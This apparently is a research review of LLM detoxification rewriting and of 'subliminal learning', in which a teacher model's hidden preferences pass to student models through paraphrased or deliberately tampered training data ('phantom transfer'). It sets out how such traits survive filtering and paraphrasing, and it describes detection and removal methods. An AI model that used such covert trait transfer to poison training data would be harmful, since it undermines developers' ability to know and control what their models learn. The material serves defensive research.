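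| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only | A polite hope that the saliva does not come into contact with the reader or their loved ones |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with sample rewrites in the prompt | "I wish you and your family well" |
| T5, a smaller model trained for the task | "i wish i could be more unvaccinated" |

Given only instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the subject of the message but reversed the wish. Given examples, it produced good wishes that the author had never expressed. The human expert removed the mention of the family but kept the hostility.

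Rewriting this message doesn't change its author's attitude. The message's purpose is to express a hostile wish, so a faithful rewrite gives the family much the same threat in milder words. Making it harmless requires inventing a different stance and attributing it to the author, and the recipient has no way of knowing.

Many toxic messages don't pose this dilemma. "What the hell is this about?" loses little without "the hell". In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) therefore limited the task to vulgar or profane language and excluded deep insults and hatred of groups. Of the 3,521 German comments they collected, all labelled toxic, offensive or hateful by earlier projects, only 1,103 were suitable for detoxifying. Their Chinese annotators could also mark a sentence as toxic but impossible to rewrite.

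Automatic scores can hide the dilemma. Pesaranghader and colleagues multiplied scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency to get a joint score. On the Reddit comments, the human rewrites scored 0.65 and the best version of GPT-DETOX scored 0.87. That version generated rewrites with many prompts and kept whichever had the highest joint score, the same measure the researchers then used to judge it.

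### Hostility without the swear words

Newer models remove toxic words very reliably, but the tone often remains. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,556 Chinese sentences and dialogues. The models had to remove the toxicity but keep the emotion, such as a customer's anger about a late delivery. The researchers had already excluded hate speech, and their annotators then discarded 2,856 of 5,132 candidates as too toxic to rewrite. The table shows results for five of the models.

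| Model | Toxic words removed | Rewrites still toxic in tone | Rewrites that turned polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 18.3% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.3% | 30.6% | 7.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 94.5% | 38.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.4% | 35.0% | 21.5% |

Among the four commercial models, the two that seldom made angry messages polite also left them toxic most often. This looks like the same dilemma on a larger scale, but it isn't the whole explanation, because Llama did badly on both measures. The tone ratings also come from a classifier, which may sometimes misclassify permissible anger as toxicity.

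Toxicity that doesn't depend on particular words was harder to remove. The models did worse when an emoji or a similar-sounding word carried the insult, and worst in long dialogues, where hostility builds up over several turns. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system with the same weakness. When a message demanded to know the size of someone's "boobs", the system made only a surface correction, changing the word to "breasts" and leaving the demand in place.

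Wang and colleagues also showed annotators two rewrites, one that kept the writer's tone and one that was overly polite, and asked which better preserved the writer's intent. The annotators chose the one that kept the tone in 79 of 100 cases, but the wording of the question favoured it. The annotators had neither written the messages nor been their intended recipients, so the result doesn't show whether an angry customer would accept either rewrite as their own.

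### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

Toxic text is also a problem in training data, and *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) proposes having a language model rewrite it. This corrects the text after it is written but before a new model learns from it. However, the new model then learns from the rewriter's choice of words as well as from the original content.

This is a concern because of subliminal learning, in which a student model trains on text written by a teacher model and acquires a trait of the teacher's that has nothing to do with the text. In the 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that introduced the idea, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, a student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

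In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether faithful paraphrases can carry a preference in the same way. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They discarded any paraphrase that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and any that contained words connected with the animal. A third model checked a sample of the remaining paraphrases and rejected only about 2 percent.

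They trained each student on 10,000 paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained other students on paraphrases the same model wrote without being told to love an animal. They also had the teacher paraphrase sentences that contradicted its own preference, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The table gives the difference between the two kinds of student, in percentage points.

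| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Transfer was strong for two of the five animals, and about as strong for those two when the sentences attacked the animal. A check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the criticism in at most 0.3 percent of these paraphrases, probably too few to explain the transfer.

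The contradictory sentences were a weak obstacle, though. Students trained on neutral paraphrases of the attacks on dolphins still chose the dolphin 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent before training. Since training on thousands of insults about dolphins didn't make students choose them less often, the insults can't be expected to cancel out the teacher's influence. The study also had no human check of the paraphrases and covered only harmless preferences.

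### How the transfer works

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like steering, because it shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction. They measured this shift, and the one that training produced in the student, as averages over many prompts *x*:

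*v*_teacher = average of [ *h*(trait instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*) ]

*v*_student = average of [ *h*_student(neutral instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*) ]

Here *h* is the original model's activations and *h*_student is the student's. As training went on, the student's shift came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's.

The direction also has a causal role. When the researchers removed it from the teacher while the teacher wrote the data, the preference barely transferred. When they undid the student's shift after training, more than half of the learned preference disappeared.

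A hypothetical example shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls. Suppose adding a certain direction makes a model more likely to name owls and also, because of how its weights happen to be set, slightly more likely to write 7 than 3. The student is trained only on number sequences with too many 7s. It can reproduce them by learning the direction, which also makes it more likely to name owls. A different model would not have this accidental link, so training it on the same numbers would not make it more likely to name owls.

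This account also predicts which traits transfer. Steering Qwen2.5-7B directly towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change which animal it named as its favourite, and none of these preferences passed to a student. Blank and colleagues found a similar mechanism in code and in paraphrases. But the preference transferred only when they trained the student with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, so subliminal learning may be less of a threat when all the weights are trained.

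### When a different model does the rewriting

In all these experiments, the biased model wrote the training text, and in Gisler's study it did the paraphrasing. Someone cleaning a dataset would normally have a neutral model rewrite biased text. Evidence that a biased paraphraser passes on its preference doesn't show that a neutral one would fail to remove a preference already in the text.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this second case in *Phantom Transfer*, a study of deliberately tampered training data. A Gemma model instructed to favour a person, country or religion wrote short answers to ordinary requests, and the researchers removed visible references to the target. GPT-5.1-mini, which did not have those instructions, then paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often students named the target when asked for their favourite person, country or religion.

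| Target | GPT-4.1, not paraphrased | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, not paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing reduced the transfer in seven of eight cases, sometimes by more than half, but rarely came close to eliminating it. Students trained on answers from an unbiased teacher almost never named the targets. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the rise for the United Kingdom may be due to chance.

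Accidents of one model's weights don't explain these results well, because the preference passed from Gemma to GPT models. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between a target and subtle patterns of wording and framing. Some of the bias may therefore have been in the meaning, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, the paraphraser changed "bin liners" to "trash bags", which removed a British trace. But it turned "Oh, love, how dreadful" into "Oh, dear, that's awful", which still sounds British. A neutral model could paraphrase Gisler's filtered sentences to separate the two explanations. If the love of dolphins disappeared, it must have been in the teacher's wording.

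Another test of a neutral rewriter used toxic text written by people. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) pretrained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words in which 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite those sentences without changing their meaning. Training on the rewritten text reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites surprisingly little. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced it significantly, while deleting as many harmless ones had less effect.

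Trhlik and colleagues suspect that Llama brought its own style and biases into the text. Or the rewriting may have worked as intended and preserved the stereotypes in politer language. This would fit the better results on toxicity itself, such as those in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which reports that rewriting the toxic passages in a training corpus cut GPT2-XL's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. Rewriting may keep a new model from learning toxic language while still letting it learn the stereotypes.

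### Finding and removing a transferred trait

Since inspecting the text doesn't reliably reveal a transferred trait, researchers have looked for other ways to catch it, before, during and after training.

Before training, a developer can search for the instruction that best explains the data, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) do in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Their method first learns a string of numbers that makes the data as probable as possible when used in place of an instruction. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. On number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal, the recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

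In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a training penalty that keeps the student close to its original behaviour. The penalty was strongest at the start and then faded. When students trained on mathematical reasoning from a biased teacher, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 0.85 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 3.32 without it. The students kept nearly all of their improvement in mathematics. Paraphrasing worked less consistently, but it was applied only to the questions, not to the biased teacher's answers.

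The researchers also compared a penalty applied only in the first third of training with an equally strong one applied only in the last third, and the early penalty worked better. This is a fairer test of timing than varying when safety data enters pretraining, because the amount of correction was the same. However, Yanagisawa and colleagues report the preference as an average over all of training, and a late penalty can't lower measurements taken before it began, so the result may exaggerate the advantage of acting early.

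After training, the trait has to come out of the weights. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) find it without knowing what it is. They have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each, and record how the weights change. A trait of the teacher's should change the weights by about the same amount every time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. The method therefore looks for a direction that is consistent across the changes:

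*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹ Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and *S* measures how much the changes vary and in which directions. When the directions vary independently, as in the invented example below, multiplying by *S*⁻¹ divides the average change in each direction by its variance.

| Direction | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
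| Skill | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.67 | 1.5 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, but after the division the trait dominates.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, from number sequences to news summaries. They computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the weights learned on the tenth. In every case they tested, they could remove enough of the direction to suppress the animal preference while the model still performed the task well. To find out what the trait was, they pushed the weights much further along the direction, until the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

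This is a deep correction made after the student had acquired the preference. The conditions were favourable because LoRA had kept the newly learned weights separate from the rest of the model. A tendency from pretraining would be much harder to isolate. The method always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher, so it can't check a single collection of rewritten text from an unknown source.
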